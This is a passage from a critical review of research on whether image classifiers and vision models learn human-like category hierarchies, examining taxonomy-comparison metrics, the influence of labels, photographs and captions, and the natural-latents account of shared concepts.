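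This weakness affects any ontology that is a tree. The narrowest category that covers a group also covers its subgroups, so there is always a path and no link scores 0 for lack of one. Schwalbe and colleagues report no score for random trees, so we can't tell how much of a value like 0.87 comes from the models. Their results for CUB, the collection of bird species, suggest it may not be much. When the models had only text to represent the species, they classified 4.4% of the photographs correctly, but their trees still scored 0.98 against both SUMO and OpenCyc.

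Tree edit distance is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into another, where each change deletes a node, inserts a node or renames a leaf. Dividing it by the number of changes needed to delete the first tree entirely and build the second from nothing gives a value between 0 and 1. To estimate the chance level, Schwalbe and colleagues generated pairs of random trees and found an average distance of about 0.35 for very small trees and about 0.54 for trees with 1,000 leaves. A distance of 0.5 between two large trees is therefore close to chance, and does not mean that the trees are half the same.

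Edit distance can also be too strict. The clustering procedure joins two groups at a time, whereas a human taxonomy may place four mammals side by side under "mammal". Four classes can be arranged in 15 different trees with two branches at every fork, and all 15 are compatible with the taxonomy.

### Ten classes

CIFAR-10 has few enough classes to check by hand. Six are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four are vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship and truck).

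Ten classes can be split into two groups in 511 ways. If the airplane is in one group, each of the other nine classes either joins it or doesn't, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possibilities, but one of these puts every class in the same group. If all splits were equally likely, a tree would have animals on one side and vehicles on the other about 0.2% of the time. A procedure that joined random groups at every step would produce this split even less often, in about one tree out of 945.

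These odds hold only if we chose the split in advance. Other splits would also have looked meaningful, such as one that put the bird and the airplane on one side, or one that separated pets and farm animals from everything else. If we would have accepted any of 20 splits, the chance of getting one of them by luck rises to about 4%.

Even from the full 1 in 511, we can conclude only that the split is not luck. The network may have grouped the animals because they have legs and fur, because they tend to stand on grass, or because of how people collected and labelled the photographs. Any of these causes would produce the same split every time, so we can't multiply the odds when a second network trained on the same photographs gives the same result.

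Kang and Lin built such trees from the errors of two networks, ResNet10 and WideResNet28, which classified 93.64% and 97.61% of the test photographs correctly. They joined the most confused classes first, as in the four-class example, but let three or more join at once if their error rates were close enough. For comparison, they looked up the ten class names in WordNet and kept only the categories needed to connect them.

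Both networks' trees arranged eight of the ten classes as WordNet does. The exceptions were the bird and the frog, which ResNet10 confused often enough for the procedure to put them in their own group. WideResNet28's tree placed the frog well apart from the other animals, which is closer to WordNet. The bird is also hard to place in other models. When Schwalbe and colleagues built a tree from photographs with SigLIP, a vision-language model, the tree grouped the bird with the deer, and their program for naming groups labelled the pair "avifaunal".

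Ten classes can be arranged in more than 34 million different trees with two branches at every fork, so agreement on eight of the classes is strong evidence against chance. But the result also depends on how the confusion matrix is read. Kang and Lin applied an earlier method to the same ResNet10 errors and got a tree they found "hard to justify". That method treats each row of the matrix as a list of numbers and measures the distance between lists, so two classes are close if the network gives similar answers for both.

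A likely reason for the bad tree is that the correct answers dominate these distances. Suppose the network classifies two unrelated classes correctly 90% of the time and spreads the remaining errors thinly. Their rows are about √(90² + 90²) ≈ 127 apart. If it classifies two similar classes correctly 97% of the time and mistakes each for the other 2% of the time, their rows are about √(95² + 95²) ≈ 134 apart. The method would join the unrelated classes first because the network classifies them less accurately.

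There are thus good technical reasons to prefer Kang and Lin's method, but the reason they give is that the other tree looks implausible. Choosing a method on that basis weakens the resemblance as evidence, just as it does when users of Blocks keep only the groups that seem plausible.

### A thousand classes

With all thousand ImageNet classes, we can measure how far down the hierarchy the match extends. Huang and colleagues did this in 2021, mainly to settle a disagreement among psychologists over whether a child needs to be taught concepts to learn how kinds of objects are related, or whether seeing many objects is enough. A network trained on single labels gets no explicit information about these relations, so researchers can use it to test what can be learned from seeing alone.

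Researchers averaged the activations in AlexNet's last layer for each class, then measured the similarity between classes by correlating these averages. The most similar pair was the toy poodle and the miniature poodle, with a correlation of 0.99, and the least similar was the snail and the fur coat, at −0.62. Across all pairs, these similarities correlated at 0.56 with the Wu–Palmer similarities from WordNet. The correlation was 0.70 within living things and 0.41 within artifacts, so the separation between living things and artifacts can't account for the whole match.

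Huang and colleagues call the network's structure "highly similar" to WordNet in their abstract, but call the correlation moderate in their discussion of limitations. The second description seems fairer, because a correlation of 0.56 means that WordNet accounts for about 31% (0.56 squared) of the variation in AlexNet's similarities. We don't know how well people's own judgements of these photographs would correlate with WordNet, and that correlation might not be much higher.

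The artifacts fit less well, as one would expect, since WordNet groups many of them by purpose, and things with the same purpose can look very different. A corkscrew and a computer, for example, are both devices. Animals in the same biological group usually have similar bodies because they share ancestry, so a classifier that groups animals by appearance will reproduce most of the zoological groups.

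The match is also better between broad groups than within them. Huang and colleagues sorted most of the classes into 19 groups, such as birds, furnishings and containers, and averaged the similarities between groups. These averages had a correlation of 0.65 with WordNet after one pass through the training photographs, when the network still got more than 90% of its answers wrong. Within the groups, the average correlation levelled off at 0.38 after about 40 passes. Part of this gap may come from the averaging, which removes noise from the comparison between groups but not from the one within them.

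Five other convolutional networks had similarities that correlated with AlexNet's at more than 0.89. The networks therefore agree with each other much better than they agree with WordNet. If we assume that two networks each have a correlation of 0.56 with WordNet and of 0.89 with each other, we can calculate how similar they remain after removing what WordNet accounts for:

(0.89 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) ≈ 0.84.

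Most of the structure the networks share is therefore not in WordNet. It might still be human in another sense, for instance if people judging similarity by eye would produce the same pattern, but a comparison with WordNet can't show whether it is.

One simple explanation for the match is that related things often appear in the same photograph. To test this, Huang and colleagues kept a single object in each picture and painted everything outside its bounding box white. An AlexNet that trained on these pictures had similarities that correlated with the original network's at 0.83. The hierarchy therefore doesn't depend on objects appearing together. (It does depend on the task, since training on a few broad classes gave a coarser structure.)

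In *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues tried to recover the taxonomy from inside a network. They recorded which neurons tend to be active together and used these correlations to give each class a position in an abstract space. They then clustered the positions into a tree and matched each cluster to the best-fitting WordNet category, discarding any cluster left without one.

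Their score counts the links that the resulting tree has in common with WordNet. The F-score is twice the number of common links divided by the total number of links in both trees. In the direct version, "German shepherd is a dog" counts as wrong, because WordNet has "shepherd dog" in between. In the transitive version it counts as right, because "dog" is still an ancestor. For networks with ImageNet's classes, the best F-scores were:

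| Network | Direct | Transitive |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, untrained | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-152 with added training on WordNet groups | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The procedure uses WordNet to name the clusters, which helps every tree fit, and Horta and colleagues report the best result from several clustering methods. Both choices also raise the score of the untrained network, which makes it a useful baseline: the increase from 0.22 to about 0.5 must come from training.

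The network in the last row had extra branches trained explicitly on the WordNet groups, much like the adapted AlexNet described earlier, yet its scores are only slightly higher. Either the network did not learn much of the taxonomy, or the method fails to recover much of what the network learned. If the method is the problem, a score of 0.5 may understate how well ordinary networks match WordNet.

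Other results vary widely with the network, the classes and the algorithm used to compute class positions. The rank correlation between the class positions in ResNet-152 and WordNet was 0.43 with one algorithm and 0.54 with another. For VGG-16 with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, it was only 0.13 and 0.09. These figures use the number of steps between classes, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.56 for AlexNet.

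Experiments on CIFAR-100 also show that ordinary training on labels doesn't teach a network enough of the human hierarchy for image search. In their 2018 paper, Barz and Denzler used a network trained this way to find pictures similar to a given one. The first results often belonged to the right class, but later ones resembled the original mainly in shape and colour and were unrelated in meaning. Barz and Denzler wanted a search for an orange to return other fruit next, so they trained a network to place the classes at distances taken from a taxonomy. This made the results much more consistent in meaning.

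### Trees from words and trees from pictures

For each of their 13 models, Schwalbe and colleagues measured how consistent the trees from photographs and the trees from written descriptions were with the human ontologies. The text trees scored 0.015 higher on average, but the standard deviation of this difference was 0.032, so the photograph trees did better in many individual comparisons. On CIFAR-10, for example, the average score against SUMO was 0.802 for photographs and 0.798 for text. The advantage of text is statistically significant but too small to justify calling only the text trees human-like.

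The two trees from a single model also differ greatly from each other. Their average edit distance was between 0.56 and 0.65, depending on the model, which is at least as far apart as random trees. If both trees closely followed the same human taxonomy, we would expect them to be more alike. Differences in how they arrange classes within a category could explain part of the distance, but it is hard to see how both trees could match the human taxonomy well.

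Schwalbe and colleagues also report a trade-off between accuracy and agreement with human ontologies. Across 156 combinations of model, dataset and type of representation, accuracy correlated with the consistency score at −0.46 for SUMO, −0.30 for Yago and −0.22 for OpenCyc. If more accurate models really had less human-like hierarchies, this would count against the shared-ontology claim, since more capable systems would be moving away from human concepts.

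However, these correlations pool four very different datasets. Accuracy is low on the bird species because they are hard to tell apart, but consistency scores are high. CIFAR-10 has high accuracy and lower consistency scores. These differences between datasets alone produce a negative correlation, even if accuracy and agreement are unrelated within each dataset.

Across the 13 models, the averages that Schwalbe and colleagues give for each model yield a correlation between accuracy and agreement of about 0.4 for SUMO, about 0.5 for Yago and almost exactly 0 for OpenCyc. With so few models, none of these is clearly different from zero, but there is no sign of a trade-off. The researchers note that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how plausible its hierarchy is. When they used a second consistency score, the pooled correlation for Yago changed from −0.30 to 0.39.

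A further experiment seems at first to support the trade-off. For each of four models, Schwalbe and colleagues trained a small network to move the representations of CIFAR-10 photographs so that the tree came closer to one that SUMO allows. The trees moved towards the target, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

The same researchers also ran the procedure with a target unrelated to human knowledge, the model's own tree with two classes swapped at random. Accuracy fell by 9 to 14 points. Most of the drop in accuracy with human hierarchies therefore seems to come from rearranging the representations at all, rather than from anything particular to those hierarchies.

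### Comparing models with people's judgements

All of these references were written by experts or compiled from text. Comparing a model with people's own responses avoids having to choose a taxonomy and can reveal differences that accuracy does not show.

Sablé-Meyer and colleagues showed people six four-sided shapes at a time. Five were the same shape in different sizes and orientations, and the sixth had one corner out of place. People found the odd one most easily among squares and rectangles and made more errors as the shapes became less regular. Monkeys did better than chance, but regularity didn't affect their accuracy.

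*Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity* (Marjieh, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of CorNet, a convolutional network whose design imitates the primate visual system, on the task. A version trained to label the 11 types of shape made errors more like the monkeys' than the people's. For another version, the researchers set the distance between two shapes according to how many geometric properties they shared, such as right angles or parallel sides. This version made errors like a person's, and its error rate rose with the irregularity of the shapes (a rank correlation of 0.88).

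The version with the fewest errors resembled neither. It had learned to give the same representation to altered copies of a picture, including rotated ones, which is almost exactly what the task requires. It outperformed the people and showed no significant effect of regularity. These shapes don't form a deep hierarchy, but the results show that a network can learn human labels, or outperform people at a task, without representing the same things as similar.

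Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, made a related comparison with pictures of ordinary objects. People chose the odd one out of three pictures. Some choices depended on broad differences between kinds of things, others on fine distinctions between similar ones. Standard vision models did not capture all of these levels well, even though ordinary training had made them highly accurate. The researchers then trained a model to imitate human judgements and used it to adjust the representations of other models, which afterwards agreed better with people at several levels.

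Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects from a language model and a multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text. They then used these choices to calculate each object's position along 66 dimensions. The objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgements, and people could interpret many of the dimensions. Unlike AlexNet, however, these models were trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people often describe dogs as animals and trucks as vehicles.

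## How labels, chosen images and captions could produce the match

The third premise of the argument is that people did not supply the match. AlexNet did not learn from human writing, but people chose its classes, took its photographs and labelled them. Models such as CLIP also learn from captions that people wrote.

The list of classes, the labels, the photographs and the captions could each make a model's groups resemble human ones. They work in different ways, so a researcher can change one, keep the others fixed and see whether the resemblance remains.

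### The list of classes

A tree contains only the classes someone chose to list, and that choice affects how prominent each branch is. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) point out in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* that ImageNet's list includes 120 breeds of dog. Two breeds usually look more alike than two classes picked at random, so almost any method that groups similar classes will produce a large, dense branch of dogs. If the list had one class for dogs and 120 for mushrooms, the same method would produce a large branch of mushrooms instead.

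We would therefore expect a group with many classes to sit higher in the tree than a human taxonomy would place it. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) found such a case in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*. They trained InceptionV3, a convolutional network, on 308 everyday classes, such as "dog", and clustered its representations of ImageNet photographs. The tree's three main branches were natural things, artificial things and dogs, which a person would put among the natural things. The researchers attribute the separate branch to ImageNet's large share of dogs.

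Toy animals, statues and carved masks fall somewhere between animals and artifacts, and ImageNet has only a few classes of this kind. With more of them, the two large groups might look less clearly separated.

Still, the list only determines which things the tree has to arrange. Listing 398 animals and 522 artifacts isn't enough to make a network confuse animals with other animals. The animals must also look more like each other than like the artifacts, at least in the photographs and to this network.

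### Labels without a tree

ImageNet's labels are one-hot, meaning that each photograph's label is a list of a thousand numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. The labels for any two classes differ in exactly two places, so they are all equally far apart. Like the training penalty, the labels don't encode any relationships between classes, including a hierarchy. This is the main argument against the suspicion that people taught the classifier their own taxonomy.

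But labels also determine which differences between photographs are worth detecting. A network can lower its penalty by detecting the shape of a dog's ears, which helps to distinguish breeds, but detecting that the dog is asleep helps little. If the same photographs were labeled by season instead, the network could lower its penalty by representing a beagle in the snow like a truck in the snow. One-hot labels could thus lead a network to the features people use, and those features could produce human-like groups even though no label specifies a group.

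One way to test this is to give a network the same photographs with different labels. Peterson and colleagues took their 308 classes from *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (Wang and Cottrell, 2015). Wang and Cottrell had asked online workers to judge which of 1,860 WordNet categories (the thousand ImageNet classes and the 860 categories above them) were at the basic level, where people usually name things ("dog" rather than "Dalmatian" or "mammal").

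Peterson and colleagues compared two InceptionV3 networks, one trained on the usual thousand labels and one on the 308 basic-level labels. They found no clear hierarchy in the thousand-class network's clusters. They also compared both networks' representations with people's similarity ratings for all 7,140 pairs of 120 pictures. The thousand-class network's representations accounted for 38% of the variation in the ratings, and the basic-level network's for 57%. After further training that included the basic labels, the thousand-class network also reached 57%.

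A network predictably groups the breeds better after learning to call them all "dog". The split between natural and artificial things is more interesting, because the network made it even though none of the 308 labels marks it. The comparison between the two networks is less secure. Peterson and colleagues downloaded the thousand-class network ready-made and trained the other themselves, so the labels may not be the only difference. They also mention earlier work in which a different network with the usual thousand labels did about as well as their basic-level one.

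Ahn and colleagues controlled the labels more tightly. They trained small networks, with about a million weights each, on photographs from 30 ImageNet categories. One network learned the 30 categories, such as "lemon" and "lion". Another learned only the 10 broader groups they belong to, such as fruit and mammals. Two more learned both sets of labels, in opposite orders. The researchers then asked 51 people to pick the odd one out of three pictures and checked how often each network made the same choice.

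When two of the three pictures came from the same group, the network trained only on the 30 categories agreed with people 87% of the time, and the networks trained on the groups agreed about 90% of the time. No model could have scored above 92%, because people don't always agree with each other. The network trained only on categories was therefore within five points of the maximum, and training with group labels added about three points. A simple classifier could also identify the correct group from the activations of the network trained only on categories for 90% of the photographs, compared with 93% for the network trained only on the groups.

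The network that had learned only "fruit" and "mammal" could also largely tell lemons from bananas. A simple classifier using its activations chose the right one of the 30 categories 80% of the time. Labels influence what a network represents, but a network also learns distinctions that training on its labels doesn't require.

Ahn and colleagues also trained a network first on meaningless groups, such as one combining flutes, lemons and lions, and then on the 30 real categories. At times it did about as well as the network that had started with real groups, both in handling distorted photographs and in resembling human brain activity. Some of the benefit of broad labels therefore seems to come from learning coarse groups before finer categories, whether or not the groups match a human taxonomy. However, the meaningless groups kept each category whole, so the labels still contained information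 about human categories.

### Eight broad classes

These experiments used few networks or few categories. In *An extremely coarse feedback signal is sufficient for learning human-aligned visual representations*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet photographs, with labels ranging from two coarse classes to the usual thousand.

The coarse labels come from an existing network, called the source, which turns each photograph into a list of numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the direction along which these lists vary most, followed by the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. For each direction, a photograph gets a 1 if it scores above the median of the whole collection and a 0 otherwise. One direction gives two classes, two give four, and three give eight. A photograph above the median on the first and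 third directions but not the second has the code 101, which puts it in class 5 (4 + 0 + 1).

A new network then starts from random weights and learns to predict the source's labels. With eight classes, a label carries at most 3 bits of information (log₂ 8), compared with about 10 bits for a thousand classes. Each of the eight classes is large and varied. When CLIP was the source, the smallest had about 94,000 photographs and the largest about 221,000.

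Mehta and Bonner's human data were about 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made among pictures of 1,854 objects. Other researchers had turned these choices into positions along 66 dimensions, as Du and colleagues did for AI models. Mehta and Bonner computed the similarity of every pair of objects from these positions and again from each network's activations, then took the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities. They used 370 objects to choose the best layer of each network and the other 1,484, which form about 1.1 million pairs, to score that layer.

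The coarse labels produced a much better match. In a comparison of 380 objects from ten broad categories, the correlation was 0.576 for a network with eight classes from CLIP and 0.392 for a network with the usual thousand. Even a network with two classes did better than the thousand-class network, and the gain levelled off at around eight classes. The eight-class network was closer to people's judgements for 82% of the 1,854 objects. Coarse networks trained on only 10,000 photographs still matched better than a thousand-class network trained on the full collection. The advantage also appeared in ResNet-50, a newer convolutional design and a vision transformer, though with a single training run for each.

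The eight-class network also did at least as well as every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, a large model from Meta that learns from unlabelled pictures. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether these leads are statistically significant, and the ready-made networks differ from the eight-class network in training data and method. The comparison with the thousand-class network is more reliable, because the two networks shared training photographs, design and training procedure.

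Classifiers resembled people more closely when most of the information in the thousand human labels was removed, which is the opposite of what we would expect if those labels had produced the resemblance. Fine labels seem to weaken the broad groups, perhaps because the network has to separate 120 breeds of dog. The added detail does not simply hide the broad groups. When Mehta and Bonner reduced both kinds of network to their main directions of variation, the one trained on coarse labels still matched people better as long as they kept three or more directions.

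However, the higher correlation may be weak evidence about finer distinctions. Separating the broad groups can be enough for a high score, as Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) also note in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*. Mehta and Bonner found an improvement in every broad category, from living things to clothing. But they scored each object by its similarity to all the others, most of which belong to other categories. A wider gap between animals and tools therefore raises the score of every animal and tool, even if the model arranges the animals no better relative to one another.

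They also compared the networks with brain recordings from people and macaques. In the higher visual areas, a network trained on eight classes resembled the brain as well as the thousand-class network did. As a control, they made classes from pixel values by shrinking each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and splitting the collection along the main directions of variation in colour and brightness. Networks trained on these labels resembled the brain far less, and in the early visual areas they did worse than an untrained network. Broad labels therefore help only if they reflect what the pictures show. The control also limits how much of the match we can attribute to the photographs, because these networks trained on the same ones and still resembled the brain far less.

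In V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, the untrained network resembled the macaque brain more closely than any trained network did. An untrained convolutional network has random weights, but its layers already pass small filters over the image and combine the results from neighbouring regions, which may be enough to resemble early vision. A high score in V1 is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything, though training did make a difference in the higher areas.

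### Where the broad classes came from

The new networks had only three bits per photograph, but Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that the size of a label doesn't limit the knowledge in the source that drew the class boundaries. CLIP's first direction separates natural objects from manufactured ones. CLIP learned from captions, so a network trained on its classes may learn a human distinction indirectly. The same problem arises with AlexNet because it learned from the thousand labels.

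Mehta and Bonner therefore repeated the experiment with other sources, including WordNet itself. For each source, the table gives the smallest number of classes at which the new network clearly matched people's similarity judgements better than the thousand-class network did:

| Source of the broad classes | Human contribution besides the photographs | Classes needed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | captions | 2 |
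| AlexNet | the thousand labels | 2 |
| Supervised vision transformer | class labels | 2 |
| DINOv3 | none | 8 |
| WordNet | the taxonomy itself | 10 |

DINOv3 is the most informative source here because it uses neither labels nor captions. Its classes worked once there were eight of them, so good broad classes do not have to come from human language. With only two or four classes, DINOv3 showed no clear advantage. Labels and captions may therefore help a network find the broadest divisions first, though the difference could also come from something else about DINOv3.

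WordNet did worse than one might expect of a human taxonomy, probably because its highest categories are of little use for sorting pictures. Its first division is between physical and abstract entities, and very few ImageNet classes are abstract. If 1% of the photographs fall on one side of a division, the label carries only about 0.08 bits on average, compared with one bit for an even split. Mehta and Bonner trained only one network for each number of WordNet classes, so small differences between the networks mean little.

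They also built a set of labels by hand from three properties: natural or manufactured, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model proposed the answers for each class, and the researchers corrected them. Such labels are useful for finding out which distinctions matter to people, but they can't show that a network would find these distinctions without human help, because people chose the distinctions.

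All of these sources also share a less obvious human contribution, the mix of images in ImageNet. The directions of greatest variation depend on that mix. CLIP's second direction has big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other, which makes more sense as a description of ImageNet than of the world. The cut at the median also depends on the mix. Artifacts make up 52% of the classes on the 2012 list, and the 2010 list that Mehta and Bonner used is probably similar, so a cut through the middle of the natural-to-manufactured direction falls close to the boundary between natural things and artifacts. If 80% of the photographs showed artifacts, the "natural" half would contain three artifacts for every two natural things.

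### Networks without labels

A more direct way to remove the influence of labels is to train without them. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph, for instance with different crops and colours, and different representations to different photographs. The training treats photographs of two beagles as different, just as it does photographs of a beagle and a tow truck, so it doesn't reward the network for placing the beagles together. Any groups must come from what the photographs have in common and from the alterations that the researchers chose.

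Takahashi and colleagues compared 27 networks with the human judgements of the same 1,854 objects. The correlation was around 0.4 for both label-trained and contrastive networks. They also clustered the objects in each network and compared the clusters with 20 broad categories that people had assigned, such as animals, food and tools. The contrastive networks did about as well as the label-trained ones and much better than untrained networks. This is good evidence for the third premise, at least for broad groups, because the contrastive networks learned without any labels.

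Takahashi and colleagues also used an existing method, Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, for a stricter test that works without the names of the objects. It starts from two tables of distances, one for people and one for a network, and tries to pair the objects using the distances alone. If people place lemons very close to oranges and far from hammers, the partners of these objects in the network should have similar distances. The procedure looks for the pairing that minimises

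Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where Dᵢⱼ is the distance between objects *i* and *j* for people, D′ₖₗ is the distance between *k* and *l* in the network, and Γᵢₖ is the weight with which the procedure pairs *i* with *k*. The sum runs over all four indices. An object counts as correct if its heaviest pairing is with itself.

The search can get stuck in a poor solution, so the researchers ran it 500 times for each network and kept the run with the smallest sum. Some CLIP models then matched around 20% of the objects correctly, and some label-trained networks around 10%. All the networks trained without labels or captions were at chance, about 0.06%. The researchers also looked at the run with the most correct pairs, a more generous measure because it uses the objects' names to choose the run. Most of the networks trained with labels or captions then reached about 10%. The best network without either,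 SEER, matched only 27 objects, or 1.46%. Takahashi and colleagues describe this as chance level, but the best of 500 random pairings would get only 0.27%.

Some of the contrastive networks also have a version trained further on ImageNet labels. In two networks from the SimCLR family, this extra training raised the share of objects paired correctly from chance to about 10%. The share paired with something from the right category rose from about 15%, which is also chance level, to more than 40%. Labels therefore greatly improve the finer match, although the networks form recognisable broad groups without them.

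Not every way of learning without labels produces these groups. One masked autoencoder, which learned by filling in missing parts of ImageNet photographs, had a correlation of only about 0.1 with people's judgements, and its clusters matched the human categories poorly. Takahashi and colleagues compared only the last layer of each network, so another layer might have done better. But if the result holds, the groups depend on what the network learns to do with the photographs as well as on the photographs themselves.

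The amount of training data may also matter. Ahn and colleagues found that a large SimCLR network handled most distortions of photographs better than their own label-trained networks, but did far worse when they reduced its size and training data to match. Contrastive learning may therefore need more pictures than labelled learning to handle distortions equally well.

### Photographs that people chose

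Contrastive networks that train on ImageNet still depend on people's choice of photographs. ImageNet's builders searched the web for the name of each category and asked online workers to keep the pictures that showed it. In most of these pictures, the photographer chose a subject, such as a dog or a truck, and put it near the middle of the frame. This suits contrastive learning, because two crops of the same picture will probably both show that subject. In a picture of a busy street, one crop might show a dog and the other a parked car.

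If people's choices produce the groups, the groups should weaken when a network learns from pictures that nobody selected or framed. SEER is a partial test of this, because it trained on about a billion Instagram pictures that nobody collected to fill a list of classes. Its clusters matched the human categories about as well as those of the other contrastive networks, so ImageNet's class list and search procedure are unlikely to have caused the broad groups. But people took the Instagram pictures too, and they presumably photograph much the same things.

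DINOv3 depends on human choices in a similar way. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) report in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* that its usual training pictures come from a pool of about 17 billion images, including public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. The pool had already passed moderation for harmful content, and further curation reduced it to 1.7 billion. The broad classes that DINOv3 supplied for Mehta and Bonner therefore came from a model trained on pictures that people had taken and filtered, some of them from ImageNet.

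Raugel and colleagues tested how much the kind of training picture matters by training three copies of a DINOv3 network with 300 million weights. Each copy learned from 10 million images, which were the usual pictures for one, satellite images for another and microscope images of cells for the third. They then showed the networks ordinary photographs and tried to predict, from the networks' activations, the brain activity of people looking at the same photographs. They also checked whether early layers matched early stages of human vision and later layers matched later stages. The kind of training picture affected the resemblance to the brain on all of these measures.

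We would expect this result if people's choice of pictures produces part of the match, but there are other explanations. Only the network trained on the usual pictures had seen photographs like those in the test. Satellite images also contain no recognisable dogs, and a network that never sees dogs can hardly form a concept of them, however natural the concept may be. Isolating the effect of human framing would require pictures of the same everyday scenes that no photographer had framed. The brain scores also don't directly show how a network groups things. The prediction method can weight some activations more than others, so two networks with different groupings could get the same score.

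Video from a head-mounted camera comes closer to the right kind of test. Takahashi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a CLIP-type model learned by matching frames from one child's head camera, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months, with what adults said to the child. It learned which words go with which objects and could recognise new examples. Nobody composed these pictures, although children turn towards interesting things and adults hold things up for them to see. But the speech served as captions and the experiment was about learning words, so it leaves open whether such video would produce a human-like hierarchy without language.

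### Captions

CLIP and similar models learn to represent a picture similarly to its own caption and differently from other captions. Suppose one photograph has the caption "our beagle, the best dog in the world" and another has "a dog asleep on the sofa". Both captions contain "dog", so their representations tend to be similar, and training makes the photographs' representations more similar too. Captions can therefore teach a model broad categories that one-hot labels don't contain. They can also convey facts that are hard to see, such as that a whale is a mammal.

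If captions have this effect, models trained on them should match people best, and Takahashi and colleagues found that they do. The correlation with human judgements was about 0.5 for CLIP models, compared with about 0.4 for the label-trained and contrastive networks. The gap was much larger in the test without names. The best CLIP model paired 26.2% of the 1,854 objects correctly and tended to match the rest with objects similar in meaning.

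CLIP models often train on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, but this doesn't seem to fully explain their lead. One of the CLIP models that paired around 20% of the objects had trained on only 12 million captioned pictures, while SEER, which trained on about a billion pictures without captions, never exceeded 1.46%. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested people and networks on different tasks, in which they had to learn from a series of images. It also found that CLIP models predicted human behaviour best, and that their training data did not fully account for this.

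The human judgements may favour models trained on captions. The odd-one-out task doesn't mention words, but someone looking at a drill, a saw and a banana will probably think of "tool". If people rely partly on names, a model that learned from names will agree with them more often, even where the pictures alone would suggest other groups. This matters a great deal for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because agreement that comes from shared language isn't evidence that the world's structure leads different learners to the same concepts. It matters less to someone who only wants a model with human concepts.

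### What each design removes

The evidence against human influence is best for broad groups such as animals and tools, which appear in contrastive networks without labels or captions. The photographs are the hardest contribution to rule out. The designs that replace ordinary photographs have so far tested resemblance to the brain or the learning of words, and not whether a class hierarchy survives. In the table, "yes" means that a design removes the human contribution at the top of the column:

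| Design | List of classes | Labels | Choice of photographs | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with the usual thousand labels | no | no | no | yes |
| Eight classes from CLIP (Mehta and Bonner) | no | partly | no | no |
| Eight classes from DINOv3 (Mehta and Bonner) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Contrastive network on ImageNet photographs (Takahashi and colleagues) | no | yes | no | yes |
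| SEER on Instagram pictures (Takahashi and colleagues) | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| CLIP on captioned web pictures (Takahashi and colleagues) | mostly | mostly | no | no |
| DINOv3 on satellite or cell images (Raugel and colleagues) | yes | yes | mostly | yes |
| CLIP-type model on a child's head-camera video | yes | yes | mostly | no (speech) |
| Untrained network | yes | yes | yes | yes |

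## Whether agreement shows that the concepts are natural

The fourth premise is that other learners, including more capable ones, would reach the same groups. Existing networks agree quite well. AlexNet's class similarities correlated at more than 0.89 with those of five other convolutional networks. But those networks had similar designs and learned the same thousand classes, so their agreement may not extend to a very different learner.

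The agreement has at least three possible explanations. The world may contain groups that any capable learner would find. The networks may find the same groups because they have similar designs, data and training goals, while another kind of learner would find different ones. Or people may have supplied the groups through labels, photographs and captions. Only the first explanation gives us much reason to expect the same groups from a future system unlike today's that learns without human data. To distinguish it from the other two, we need a definition of a natural concept that doesn't depend on agreement.

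### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives such a definition. A latent variable, such as the temperature of a gas, is a quantity that isn't directly observed but is used in a model to explain the observations. Suppose we divide a system into parts X₁, …, Xₙ. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over these parts if it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent of each other once we know Λ:

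P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ).

The second is redundancy, which means that each part alone is enough to determine Λ. There are functions f₁, …, fₙ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ).

In a gas at equilibrium, we can measure the same temperature in any small region, so temperature is redundant across regions. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the motion of the molecules in one region from their exact motion in a distant one, so temperature also mediates between regions.

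Real cases usually meet these conditions only approximately. For redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell require that H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about Λ after seeing one part, is at most a small number of bits. Whether this holds depends on how we divide the system. A single roll of a loaded die reveals little about the die's bias, so the bias is not redundant over single rolls. If we treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the next 500 as another, each part gives a good estimate of the bias, and the bias is approximately a natural latent over the two.

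The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who may use different latent variables. It assumes that they make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, that they agree on this division into two parts, and that each agent's latent mediates between the parts. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

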